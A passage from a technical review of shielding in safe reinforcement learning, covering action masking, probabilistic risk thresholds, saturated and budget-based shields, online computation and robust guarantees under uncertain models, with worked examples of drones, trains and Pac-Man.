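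The result for masking is weak evidence about masking in general, because on continuous actions the researchers had to use their own range-shrinking method, which can exclude many safe actions. They also cite an earlier comparison in autonomous driving in which agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. In another comparison, on power systems, a failsafe controller worked better than random replacement. The ranking evidently depends on the task and on how good the failsafe action is.

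### Shielded training on grids

Newer experiments with masks show larger gains. For the demonstration with the ramming drone, Könighofer and colleagues trained PPO with and without a mask for about 120,000 steps, five times each. The masked agent learned much faster because the shield handles the hard part of the task, dodging the other drone, so the agent only has to learn the route.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a tool that computes shields and connects them to standard training software in Python. It comes with MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid environments with slippery tiles and hostile agents. The library generates the shield's model from the environment, so users do not have to write it themselves.

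In one environment, the agent must cross slippery tiles beside lava. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into the lava. Agents whose shields allowed a small risk reached a high reward early, with few violations. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but slipped into the lava throughout training.

In another environment, an adversary patrols a fixed route. The shield uses a worst-case model of the adversary's movements and permits no risk. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture. The unshielded agent never learned to evade the adversary effectively, and its reward stayed low.

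*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simpler example of how an agent can fail to learn without a shield. The agent crosses a frozen lake with holes and slips in an unintended direction with probability 0.05. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into a hole. In five runs with each setup, the shielded agent learned the task, while the unshielded one stayed in the safe area near its starting point.

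The setup of all these experiments favors shielding. The shield's model closely matched the simulated environment, in MiniGridSafe by construction, and the shields masked discrete actions, so the credit problem did not arise. Pranger and Könighofer's tool also offers a post-shield that works with any learning algorithm, but they warn that its corrections can bias what the agent learns.

### Choosing the safe action that serves the task

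A shield that always substitutes the same safe action can prevent every collision but also keep the drone from completing its task. If the agent keeps proposing to fly into a new wall and the shield keeps replacing this action with "stop", the drone will hover until its battery runs out.

In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) choose the substitute action by its expected effect on the task. Dyna-Q is a form of Q-learning that also learns a model of the environment and uses it to generate simulated experience. Their shield checks whether the agent's policy will stay safe for the next *N* steps. If not, the program copies the agent's estimates for nearby states and updates the copy in simulation, with the shield's corrections included. The agent then chooses its next action from the updated copy. The shield checks this action again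 before the agent takes it, so an error in the simulation can cause a detour but not a collision.

The researchers trained an agent on a small grid and then changed the grid. In one test, new obstacles blocked the learned route. In another, a gate that had been open during training stayed closed until the third step. The table gives the path length relative to the shortest possible path, averaged over six starting cells, and the computing time per step.

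| Method | New obstacles: path length | Seconds per step | Closed gate: path length | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrained on the changed grid | 1.000 | 0.718 | 1.354 | 0.729 |
| Shield that substitutes "stop" | stuck | – | 1.000 | 0.747 |
| Predictive shield, *N* = 0 | stuck | – | 1.073 | 0.862 |
| Predictive shield, *N* = 1 | 1.062 | 1.150 | 1.058 | 0.936 |
| Predictive shield, *N* = 2 | 1.046 | 1.764 | 1.050 | 0.965 |

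The unshielded agent collided in both tests. Looking one step ahead was enough to find a way around the obstacles without retraining. At the gate, the "stop" shield did best, but only because the gate happened to open soon. If it had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, a detour would have been better than waiting under the "stop" shield.

Jin and colleagues prove that the method is safe. They also argue, without a full proof, that it finds the best safe policy if the model is complete, the horizon covers every reachable state, nothing in the environment moves and the learning parameters are suitable. Moving obstacles are much harder to handle, because an obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half the cells in the grids used in these experiments. The predictive shield also does not satisfy minimal interference,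 because it intervenes before the last moment at which a correction would be enough.

### Fewer interventions in robot control

Intervening early can be worthwhile when the corrections are unpleasant. For example, a robot arm that keeps making emergency stops next to a person is safe but slow, and the sudden braking is hard on the person and the hardware.

Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from a shield that runs at a higher frequency than the agent. At each short time step, it checks whether the robot could carry out one more step of the planned motion and still stop before hitting anything. If not, the robot follows the last stopping maneuver that passed the check. They add an earlier check that covers the agent's entire action, which lasts several of these steps, and a stop after it. If the action fails this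 check, the program tries random alternatives until one passes or projects the target position to a reachable point nearby.

In a simulated test, a six-jointed arm had to reach a target near a moving person. With the shield alone, the agent triggered a failsafe stop in up to 7.5% of its steps early in training and in 2.5% once trained. Adding either random replacement or projection reduced that figure to about 0.25%. Projection slightly lowered performance, while random replacement did not. In a separate navigation benchmark, random replacement was less effective because it often found no alternative action that passed the check, but projection still cut interventions sharply.

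Thumm and colleagues also tried a fixed penalty for each intervention, which is similar to the method that did best in the earlier benchmark. In one navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect on the number of interventions. A penalty of 0.1 made the agent prioritize avoiding the shield above everything else, and its task performance dropped drastically. The usable range for this task lies somewhere between these two values, and designers have to find the range again for each new task.

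### Faster learning or lasting dependence

A shield can speed up learning because the agent doesn't waste training time on crashes. This helps most when rewards are rare and an unprotected agent would seldom survive long enough to earn one. The grid experiments are good evidence for this, but only for tasks where avoiding danger is the main difficulty and the shield's model is accurate. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that a shield can also hinder learning. A restrictive shield can keep the agent away from the best policy, and it can deprive the agent of experience of unsafe states that would help it generalize.

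The more serious objection is that a shielded agent never learns what is dangerous. Under masked Q-learning, the agent never tries flying into a wall, so its value estimate for that action either stays at an arbitrary starting value or, with a neural network, is extrapolated from other states. If engineers remove the mask, the agent may choose that action because its estimate happens to be the highest.

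*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) mentions that the shield can be discarded after training or kept as a runtime monitor, and that keeping it is particularly useful if the learned policy has no safety guarantee. Discarding it is harmless only if the policy reliably repeats the choices it made under the shield, which is easy to arrange for a small table of states but hard to establish for a neural network.

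If the agent has not learned which actions are unsafe, a shield that stays in place still prevents the violations its model covers, but it has to intervene more often. Penalties for unsafe proposals can teach the agent to need fewer interventions, within the limits that Thumm and colleagues found. Under a mask, the agent's dependence on the shield is harder to see because the agent can never propose a forbidden action. The dependence can become visible when the shield changes. For example, if an airspace reopens and the new shield permits a route that the old one always blocked, the agent will rank that route using an estimate that isn't based on experience.

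## Shields that limit the probability of harm

A shield can rule out every violation only if the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does, and many real systems do not meet this condition. A drone cannot rule out a collision with an aircraft that behaves erratically enough, and sensors and motors occasionally fail. A model that omits such failures is too optimistic, while a game in which the environment may cause one at every step is so pessimistic that it can leave the agent no safe action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends keeping the probabilities that the game leaves out and accepting a small risk. A probabilistic shield does this by blocking an action only if the risk exceeds a chosen risk threshold.

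### The smallest achievable risk

The risk of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, which the shield does not know. The usual solution is to assume that the agent will act as safely as possible from then on. Let *x<sub>h</sub>*(*s*) be the smallest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within *h* steps from state *s*. It equals 1 if *s* is unsafe, and *x*<sub>0</sub>(*s*) = 0 for every other state. For the remaining cases,

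$$\text{risk}_h(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,x_{h-1}(s'),\qquad x_h(s)=\min_a\ \text{risk}_h(s,a),$$

where *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s*′. Dynamic programming solves these equations one horizon at a time. The values for one step give the values for two steps, and so on. The running time grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

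Suppose the drone is in cell 4A, next to the building, and can only fly north or east. If it flies north, the wind carries it into the building with probability 0.05. If it flies east, it is certain to hit the building, so the smallest achievable risk over one step is 0.05. In the safety game, the same cell counts as dangerous because the environment can force a crash from there.

The horizon is finite because small risks add up. If a motor fails with probability 0.001 per step, the chance of a failure is about 2% over 20 steps, 63% over 1,000 steps and nearly 100% over 10,000. Over an infinite horizon, every action would look equally unsafe. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, add that errors in a learned model accumulate as the horizon grows. Designers can set the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery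 life or the duration of an emergency procedure.

A shield that looks only a few steps ahead can detect a danger too late to avoid it, but looking further ahead normally requires a complete model of the environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) try to avoid needing such a model by training a separate estimator on one-step risks. The estimator predicts whether the agent will complete an "option", a sequence of steps chosen as a unit, without a violation. Training was considerably safer than with a step-by-step shield, and task performance was about the same.

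### Absolute and relative thresholds

With an absolute threshold ε, the shield allows an action if its risk is at most ε. The agent may reach a state where every action has a risk above ε, so the designer must provide a fallback, such as landing or taking the safest action available.

Jansen and colleagues use a relative threshold instead. For a number δ between 0 and 1, their shield allows action *a* in state *s* if

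$$\delta\cdot \text{risk}_h(s,a)\ \le\ \min_{a'}\ \text{risk}_h(s,a').$$

With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows every action. With δ = 0.5, it allows actions with up to twice the lowest available risk. The shield always allows the safest action, so the agent always has at least one action to choose.

The drawback is that the rule's strictness depends on the lowest risk available. If that risk is 0.4, a shield with δ = 0.5 accepts a risk of 0.8. If it is zero, the shield blocks even a one-in-a-million risk, for any δ above 0. Every test problem in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) had a risk-free policy, so the relative threshold blocked every risky action, just as a classical shield would.

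Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the game *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. They estimated the ghosts' behavior from observations in small mazes. They left the dots out of the safety model, which reduced it from about 10<sup>50</sup> states to 10<sup>12</sup>. They computed the risks ten steps ahead for one ghost at a time and combined the results. Over 300 training games in the smallest maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won from 4% to 84%. With two ghosts the share rose from 4% to 40%, and with three from 1% to 7%. With four ghosts in the largest maze, the agent never won, although the shield improved its score. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep several ghosts from encircling the player.

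In a second test, forklifts in a warehouse had to avoid each other on the way to a crowded exit. An unshielded agent delivered all its packages without a collision in 16% of runs. Shielding only the two crossings nearest the exit raised this to 31%, and shielding eight raised it to 71%. Shielding more crossings made little further difference, so a designer can sometimes save computation by shielding only the critical places.

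*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses absolute thresholds in its demonstration with a drone in the wind. The researchers looked 20 steps ahead and compared thresholds of 0.00, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. With a threshold of zero, the drone took a long detour around a building and earned less reward. Thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 left most of the useful routes open and removed the worst ones. With these thresholds, the drone flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls than the unshielded drone. These two agents also learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded agent and the one with a threshold of zero.

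### The risk of one step and the risk of a whole run

With a threshold of 0.05, the drone may still crash on more than 5% of its flights. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with the example of an agent that must make four moves. At each move, action A is safe, while action B leads to a violation with probability 0.1 and otherwise has the same effect as A. The specification limits the probability of a violation over all four moves to 0.1. A policy that takes B once meets this limit exactly, but one that takes B twice has a total risk of 0.19.

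Suppose the agent has reached the second move and wants to take B. A shield could respond in three ways:

- It could allow B, because the risk from this point on is only 0.1 if the agent takes A afterwards.
- It could allow B only if the agent did not take B on the first move.
- It could always block B here, whatever happened before.

Most probabilistic shields follow the first rule, which judges each step afresh. The same reasoning applies at every move, so the shield also allows B on the third and fourth moves. An agent that always takes B then has a total risk of

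$$1-0.9^4\approx 0.34,$$

more than three times the limit. Over 20 moves the risk would be 88%.

The second rule keeps the total within the limit, but it penalizes the agent for a risk that did no harm. An agent that took B and survived is in the same position as one that took A. According to the review, shields of this kind also tend to be conservative and hard to compute. The third rule is safe in this example, but in other cases it can block every action even when safe policies exist.

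Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can make a violation highly likely under their shield. One remedy would be to assume that the agent always acts as dangerously as possible after the current action, but this can leave the agent with no permitted action. Researchers still use the step-by-step rule because it takes little computation. For example, to keep the computation tractable, the shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* ignores the risks already taken.

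The step-by-step rule is reasonable for filtering out clearly reckless actions, but it is not enough if a regulator or operator has set a maximum probability of an accident per flight.

### Why no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive

A classical shield is both safe and maximally permissive. Heck and colleagues proved that for every limit on the probability of harm strictly between 0 and 1, there is a small MDP in which no shield has both properties, even if it remembers the entire history.

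The proof uses a system with two branches. For example, wind might carry a drone into the left or right corridor with probability 0.5 each. In each corridor, a cautious action avoids a crash and a reckless action always causes one. The total probability of a crash must not exceed 0.5.

| Policy | Left corridor | Right corridor | Crash probability | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reckless | cautious | 0.5 | yes |
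| 2 | cautious | reckless | 0.5 | yes |
| 3 | reckless | reckless | 1 | no |

Suppose the drone is in the left corridor and the agent proposes the reckless action. The shield cannot distinguish policy 1 from policy 3 at this point, because they differ only in the corridor the drone didn't enter. A maximally permissive shield must let policy 1 proceed, so it has to allow the action. It also has to allow the reckless action in the right corridor, by the same argument with policy 2. It therefore lets policy 3 through unchanged, and the drone always crashes.

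A limit on the probability of harm is hard to enforce with a shield because the probability depends on all the runs a policy could produce, and the shield observes only one. If the limit is zero, the shield needs no information about the other runs, because a single risky action in the observed run proves that the policy violates the specification.

The union argument for classical shields fails for the same reason. A shield that allows recklessness only on the left or only on the right is safe, but the union of these two shields, which allows it on both sides, is not. Adalat and colleagues found the same conflict between two agents that must not both choose 1, although the missing information there was the other agent's action rather than what the same agent would have done in other circumstances.

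### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

If a shield cannot have both properties, it can keep one in full and weaken the other. Heck and colleagues define two shields that do this by making opposite assumptions about the paths they don't observe.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible on all other paths. It keeps a running total of the extra risk that the agent has taken on the observed path. If the agent takes actions *a*<sub>0</sub>, …, *a<sub>t</sub>* in states *s*<sub>0</sub>, …, *s<sub>t</sub>*, this total is

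$$R_t=\sum_{k=0}^{t}\Pr(\text{path up to } s_k)\,\big(\text{risk}(s_k,a_k)-x(s_k)\big),$$

where risk and *x* are the quantities defined earlier, without a fixed horizon. If the agent randomizes, the formula uses the average risk of its choice. The shield allows an action as long as *R<sub>t</sub>* is at most the limit minus *x*(*s*<sub>0</sub>), the unavoidable risk at the start. Otherwise it permits only the safest actions.

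In the four-move example, taking B on the first move adds 0.1 to the total and uses up the whole allowance. Taking B again on the second move would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield blocks it. The optimistic shield therefore enforces the limit in this example, where the only branches are violations. It fails at the fork, where the reckless action adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on each side. Each addition is just within the limit, so the shield allows the action on both sides.

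The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as dangerously as possible on all other paths. It adds up how much safer the agent's actions have been than the worst possible ones, and allows a risky action only after this total is large enough. In the four-move example, the worst policy has a risk of 0.3439, so the agent must first remove 0.2439. Taking A on the first three moves removes 0.0729, 0.081 and 0.09, which is exactly enough. The shield therefore allows B only on the fourth move, after three moves of A. At the fork, it never allows the reckless action.

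The optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that meets the limit, but its safety guarantee is weak. The actions taken on the observed path could always have come from some safe policy, but the policy as a whole may exceed the limit. The pessimistic shield keeps every policy within the limit, but its guarantee of permissiveness is weak. It blocks an action only if some unsafe policy could have produced the same behavior so far. A shield with a relative threshold may not provide even these weak guarantees.

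Neither design worked well in experiments. The pessimistic shield permitted the same actions as the classical shield, and the optimistic shield blocked only a few clearly dangerous ones.

### Saturated shields

The pessimistic shield is stricter than necessary. At the fork, a shield could safely allow the reckless action in one of the two corridors. Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if every policy it allows stays within the limit and it could not allow more policies without losing this property.

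There are usually many saturated shields. At the fork, a shield can allow the reckless action with probability up to *p* on the left and up to 1 − *p* on the right. The total risk is at most 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5, and every *p* from 0 to 1 gives a different saturated shield. None of them is more permissive than the others, so someone has to decide where the agent may take risks.

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but their proof gives no general way to compute one. Instead, they build shields step by step from records of what an agent tried to do. The first shield allows only the safest actions. For each recorded choice, the program allows that choice too and computes the crash probability of the worst policy the enlarged shield would permit. If this probability exceeds the limit, the program removes the choice. The shield stays safe throughout and moves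 toward a saturated one, though it may never reach it. The order of the records matters, because useless risks added early can leave no room under the limit for useful ones later.

The program can also build the shield while the agent is operating, but it may update the shield only between episodes. Updating it at every step is unsafe, even though each version of the shield is safe on its own. Suppose the drone enters the left corridor and proposes the reckless action. Allowing that action only in the left corridor keeps the total risk at 0.5, so the program allows it at once and the drone crashes. If the wind had carried the drone to the right, the program would have allowed the reckless action there for the same reason, and the drone would also have crashed. If updates wait until the end of the episode, the shield blocks the first attempt, and by the next episode it allows the reckless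 action in only one corridor.

The researchers compared these shields on a slippery corridor, a power-management problem and two drone deliveries. The largest model had about 87,000 states. The table shows results for agents trained only for reward. Each cell gives the probability of a violation, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The additive threshold is a variant of the relative threshold that permits a fixed amount of risk above the lowest available. "Recorded" means a shield built in advance from a million steps of the agent's behavior, and "updated" means one built between episodes.

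| Task (limit) | No shield | Classical | Additive threshold | Updated | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor (0.1) | 0.125 | 0.000 / 2% | 0.000 / 2% | 0.100 / 20% | 0.100 / 20% |
| Power management (0.05) | 0.479 | 0.000 / 77% | 0.479 / 100% | 0.047 / 84% | 0.050 / 85% |
| Small drone grid (0.2) | 0.240 | 0.000 / 21% | 0.240 / 100% | 0.160 / 54% | 0.200 / 66% |
| Large drone grid (0.2) | 0.912 | 0.000 / 16% | 0.139 / 92% | 0.197 / 73% | 0.200 / 74% |

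The new shields stayed within the limit and usually restricted the agent less than the other shields that stayed within it. The additive threshold was unpredictable. On the large drone grid it happened to do better than the new shields, but on the power-management task it blocked nothing, and the risk was almost ten times the limit.

The advantage was much smaller for an agent that chose its actions at random. On the small drone grid, the recorded shield allowed 72% of this agent's choices, the same as the classical shield, probably because such an agent seldom repeats a history and its records are therefore little help in predicting the next run. Shields that ignore the history learn faster from the same records. They worked well for power management. On the small drone grid with a limit of 0.2, however, such a shield allowed only 24% of the greedy agent's choices, compared with 66% for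 the shield with memory.

Checking an action was fast, at more than 700 decisions per second even in the slowest case. The experiments used agents with fixed policies, though, so they don't show how well an agent learns under a shield that changes between episodes. The method also requires exact knowledge of the MDP.

### Carrying the risk budget in the state

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) solves the problem of total risk by adding the remaining risk budget to the agent's state. Each state becomes a pair (*s*, *q*), where *s* is the original state and *q* is the highest probability of a violation allowed from that point on. At the start, *q* equals the limit for the whole run.

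At each step, the agent chooses an action and also decides how much budget *q*′(*s*′) it will have in each possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if

$$\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,q'(s')\le q\qquad\text{and}\qquad q'(s')\ge\beta(s')\ \text{ for every } s',$$

where β(*s*′) is an upper bound on the smallest achievable risk from *s*′. The first condition prevents the agent from handing out more risk than it has. The second prevents it from promising to be safer than is possible. An unsafe state always costs a budget of 1. If the agent randomizes over actions, the first condition applies to the average.

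In the four-move example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. Taking B uses 0.1 × 1 of it, so if the agent survives, its budget is zero and it can only take A from then on. If it takes A first, it keeps the 0.1 for later. At the fork, the agent starts with 0.5 and must divide this before the wind determines which corridor it enters. It can give one corridor a budget of 1 and the other 0, or give each 0.5, but it cannot give both a budget of 1.

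This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns shields that observe only the history and the current proposal. Here the agent must also declare in advance how it will distribute its risk over the branches, which is the information the shield at the fork lacked. Dividing the budget amounts to choosing *p* in the saturated shields, except that the learning algorithm makes the choice and can put the risk where it yields the most reward.

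Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that an agent whose choices depend only on the augmented state stays within the limit during and after training. They also prove that with exact values of β, the best policy in the augmented MDP is the best of all policies that meet the limit. With approximate values, the result approaches this optimum as β becomes more accurate, provided that some policy stays strictly below the limit.

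The bound β must not be too low, or the shield would let the agent enter states riskier than its budget allows. The standard algorithm for an unlimited horizon starts from zero and approaches the true risk from below, so stopping it early gives values that are too low. The researchers therefore used interval iteration, which also computes an upper bound.

The experiments covered several grid worlds, a media-streaming buffer and a version of *Pac-Man* with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. The limits on the probability of harm ranged from 0.001 to 0.05, and the shielded agent stayed within them throughout training. It also clearly outperformed two standard algorithms for constrained learning, which learned to stay within the limits but did not earn a good reward in every environment.

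This approach makes the learning problem larger, since the agent must learn how to use its budget as well as how to do its task. In most environments, it learned only slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent. It learned much more slowly in the two environments where it had to cross a bridge or walk around lava, while the unshielded agent took the dangerous direct route.

Because the budget is part of the state, the agent can observe everything the shield's decision depends on, which is the condition for learning to converge under a fixed shield. The method assumes known transition probabilities, although *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a shield can admit exactly the safe policies when only a range of probabilities is known. *ProSh* (2025) replaces the model with a learned estimate of risk, so its guarantee depends on that estimate's accuracy. Its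 theoretical results focus on deterministic environments.

### Computing risks between decisions

Computing the risk of every action in every state beforehand can take a long time. The largest *Pac-Man* maze took Jansen and colleagues about six hours, even with a horizon of ten steps. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) instead compute risks while the system runs, and only for situations it may soon reach.

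One method suits agents that do not have to decide at every step. For example, a service robot that enters a corridor has no decision to make until the next junction. While the robot travels, the shield builds a small Markov decision process with all the positions that the robot and the other agents could reach by then and for a fixed number of steps afterwards. It computes the risk of each exit from the junction and blocks the ones that are too dangerous. If another agent makes a decision before the robot arrives, the shield can repeat the calculation with less uncertainty. Since the method needs no complete model in advance, it also works in environments that are very large or that change.

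The method was tested on a two-player version of the game *Snake*, in which each snake must avoid hitting itself or the other snake. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. With 20 steps, the average was below a second, but the slowest calculation took about three seconds. The time grows exponentially with the horizon, and near 30 steps the slowest calculations took minutes, which would be acceptable in a factory where each task takes several minutes. The method gives no upper bound on computing time, so the agent must be able to wait safely if the result is late. This is possible for a robot that can stop at a junction but harder for a fixed-wing aircraft, which can't stop in the air.

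In 100 games with the shield active, an agent trained under the shield won 96, while one trained without it won only 54. Könighofer and colleagues then trained agents with neural networks and removed the shield to see what they had learned. In one setting that rewarded aggressive play, the agent trained without a shield won 870 of 1,000 unshielded games and the agent trained with one won 698. Subtracting 100 points for every blocked action during training raised the second agent's wins to only 776, so such penalties only partly remove an agent's dependence on its shield. One possible reason is that the penalty applies to an action that may cause a collision only several moves later, which makes the connection harder to learn. With a strict shield active during play, all the agents won between 906 and 925 games and none lost through a collision.

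## Guarantees when the model is uncertain, learned or incomplete

Every guarantee described so far is conditional. For a classical shield it has two premises: the system starts in the winning region *W*, and the model includes everything the real system can do. If *T*<sub>real</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the set of states that can really follow action *a* in state *s*, then

$$T_{\text{real}}(s,a)\subseteq T(s,a)\ \text{ for all } s,a\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{every shielded run from } W \text{ satisfies the specification.}$$

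Alshiekh and colleagues explicitly assume that an MDP can describe the environment and that the designers have already constructed an abstraction of it. A probabilistic shield also relies on the transition probabilities being correct, because it uses them in its calculations. In both cases, if the assumptions are false, the theorem no longer bounds how often violations occur.

### Four ways the premise can fail

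The model's transition probabilities may be wrong. Suppose the wind blows the drone into a building on 5% of flights north from a certain cell, and engineers estimate this risk from ten trial flights. They see no crash with probability 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60, and a shield computed from the observed frequencies then treats the move as harmless. In the experiments in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, shields built this way often missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate.

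The model may omit a feature that affects safety. A train moving at 30 meters per second with brakes that slow it by 1 m/s² needs 450 meters to stop on level track. On a downhill gradient of about 3%, gravity cancels 0.3 m/s² of the braking, and the train needs 643 meters. A shield whose model omits the slope can therefore start braking almost 200 meters too late.

A sensor may report the wrong state. In the earlier example, a drone two cells west of a wall could safely fly north, south or west, while a drone one cell from the wall could safely fly only west. If the drone is one cell from the wall but the sensor reports two, the shield allows it to fly north, which may take it into the wall.

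Observations and actions may also be delayed. A car traveling at 15 meters per second that brakes at 5 m/s² stops in 22.5 meters. If half a second passes between the measurement and the braking, the car travels another 7.5 meters first, so a shield that ignores the delay intervenes too late.

### Sets of probabilities instead of exact ones

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* handles uncertain transition probabilities with a robust MDP, which gives each action in each state a set of possible probability distributions over the next state. The shield must keep the risk within the limit whichever distribution an adversary picks from this set at each step. This adversary has less freedom than the environment in a safety game, which can choose any possible outcome.

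As in the earlier method of Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, the state includes the remaining risk budget *q*, and the agent divides it among the possible next states. The shield now checks this division against the worst distribution in the set 𝒫(*s*, *a*):

$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,q'(s')\le q,$$

where *q*′(*s*′) is the budget assigned to *s*′. Each such budget must still be at least β(*s*′), which is now an upper bound on the smallest achievable risk under the worst distributions in the sets.

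In the earlier four-move example, action B led to a violation with probability 0.1, the limit for the whole run. Suppose engineers know only that this probability is between 0.05 and 0.15. The shield must use the upper bound, 0.15, so it blocks an agent that would always take B on the first move. It allows an agent that takes B on that move with probability 2/3 and otherwise avoids it, because the average risk is then 2/3 × 0.15 = 0.1.

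The researchers learn the sets from samples. They try each action in each state many times in a simulator and count the outcomes. A standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval, turns the counts for a transition into a range that misses the true probability with probability at most τ. With ψ transitions, all the ranges are correct together with probability at least 1 − ψτ. For an outcome that never occurs in *N* trials, the range runs from 0 to

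$$1-(\tau/2)^{1/N}.$$

For a single transition and 95% confidence, 100 flights without a crash put the upper end of the range for the crash probability at 0.036. If the model has 1,000 transitions and all their ranges must hold at once with 95% confidence, the same 100 flights give an upper end of 0.10. Lowering that to 0.001 takes about 10,000 flights without a crash.

The resulting guarantee contains two probabilities. The limit *p* means that at most a fraction *p* of runs should end in a violation. The 95% confidence concerns the sampling. If the samples were misleading, the violation rate may exceed *p* for as long as the shield is in use.

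The soundness theorem covers every policy the shield allows. Each of them keeps the probability of a violation at or below *p*, for all distributions in the sets. The optimality theorem concerns the converse. For every policy that is safe in this sense, the shield allows one that earns almost as much. If the total reward of a run always lies between −*B* and *B*, the difference is at most 2*B*ε, where

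$$\varepsilon=\frac{\lVert\beta-\beta^*\rVert}{\lVert\beta-\beta^*\rVert+p-\beta(s_0)}.$$

Here β* is the exact smallest achievable risk in the worst case, ‖β − β*‖ is the largest error of β in any state, and *s*<sub>0</sub> is the initial state. If β is off by 0.001 and the unavoidable risk at the start is 0.05 below the limit, ε is about 0.02 and the loss is at most 4% of *B*. If β is exact, there is no loss. The optimality theorem requires β(*s*<sub>0</sub>) to be below *p*. If the shield uses a simplified model, each history in that model must also correspond to a single history of the real system.

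If the true probabilities lie in the learned sets, soundness carries over to the real system. Near-optimality does too, with an additional loss that shrinks as the sets narrow.

Samples alone can't show that a transition is impossible, however often it fails to occur. The method therefore requires either that engineers know which transitions are possible, or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. In the second case, enough samples can make it very unlikely that a possible transition has gone unnoticed. Either assumption requires less prior knowledge than an exact model would.

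The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and *Pac-Man*, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. Every robust shield the program could build met the required safety level. With few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit, as in one version of *Pac-Man*. Rewards started low and approached those of a shield with the exact model as the number of samples grew. The shields built from observed frequencies often earned more but missed the safety level.

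The safety figures are fairly coarse, since they come from 15 test episodes for each of three training runs. The theorem is stronger evidence than these tests, but it depends on the simulator, which supplies the samples. If the simulated wind is weaker than the real wind, more samples narrow the ranges without correcting them.

### Proofs with adjustable bounds

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* adds missing features to the model as unknown quantities. An expert writes equations for the system and proves a safety formula that holds for all values of these quantities within certain bounds. During operation, measurements tighten the bounds, and the shield uses the tighter bounds in the formula without needing a new proof.

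The main example is a train that must not pass a point *e*. Every *T* seconds at most, the agent chooses between braking at rate *B* and accelerating at rate *A*. On level track, the shield allows a train at position *x* with speed *v* to accelerate if

$$x+vT+\tfrac12AT^2+\frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B}\le e.$$

The first three terms give the train's position after *T* seconds of acceleration, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, which handles continuous motion without dividing positions and speeds into cells.

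Suppose the slope is unknown and changes the acceleration by *f*(*x*). The expert knows an upper limit *F* for this effect and a limit *k* on how fast it changes per meter of track. A shield that uses only *F* must assume braking at rate *B* − *F*. With the earlier values and *F* = 0.3, this gives a stopping distance of 643 meters.

If a measurement shows that the track is level at the train's position, the shield can assume a higher braking rate. The train will stop within 643 meters in any case, so the slope effect before it stops can't exceed 643*k*, or 0.13 m/s² with *k* = 0.0002. The assumed braking rate rises to 0.87 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to about 516 meters, so the train can keep its speed for longer.

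A slope measurement applies only near where the train took it. As the train moves on, the shield loosens its bound on the slope at a rate of *kv*, which makes the shield stricter again until the next measurement. Other unknowns, such as a constant error in the brakes, stay the same everywhere. Bounds on these can only tighten, and the proof must show that a tighter bound never makes a safe state unsafe.

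Measurements are noisy, so each new bound may be wrong with some small probability ε. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a measurement ω<sub>*i*</sub> taken at position *x<sub>i</sub>* gives

$$f(x)\le \omega_i+k\,|x-x_i|+\sigma z_\varepsilon$$

with probability at least 1 − ε, where *z*<sub>ε</sub> is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ε. Averaging *n* measurements divides the noise term by √*n*, but it also brings in measurements from further away, which increases the middle term. The agent can learn how many measurements to combine.

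Each update also uses part of a fixed safety budget. Once the budget is gone, the shield stops updating its bounds from noisy measurements, but the existing proof still protects the agent. The main theorem guarantees that an entire run is safe with probability at least one minus the initial budget.

The agent must decide which measurements to combine and how much budget to use without seeing the measured values. Otherwise it could measure the slope ten times and keep only the most favorable result. For a similar reason, the shield never reuses a measurement in a later control step.

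The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks, one of them in two settings. The table gives the average return for each type of agent and the number of crashes during training without a shield. The fixed shield uses the same formula but never updates its bounds. Neither shield allowed any crashes.
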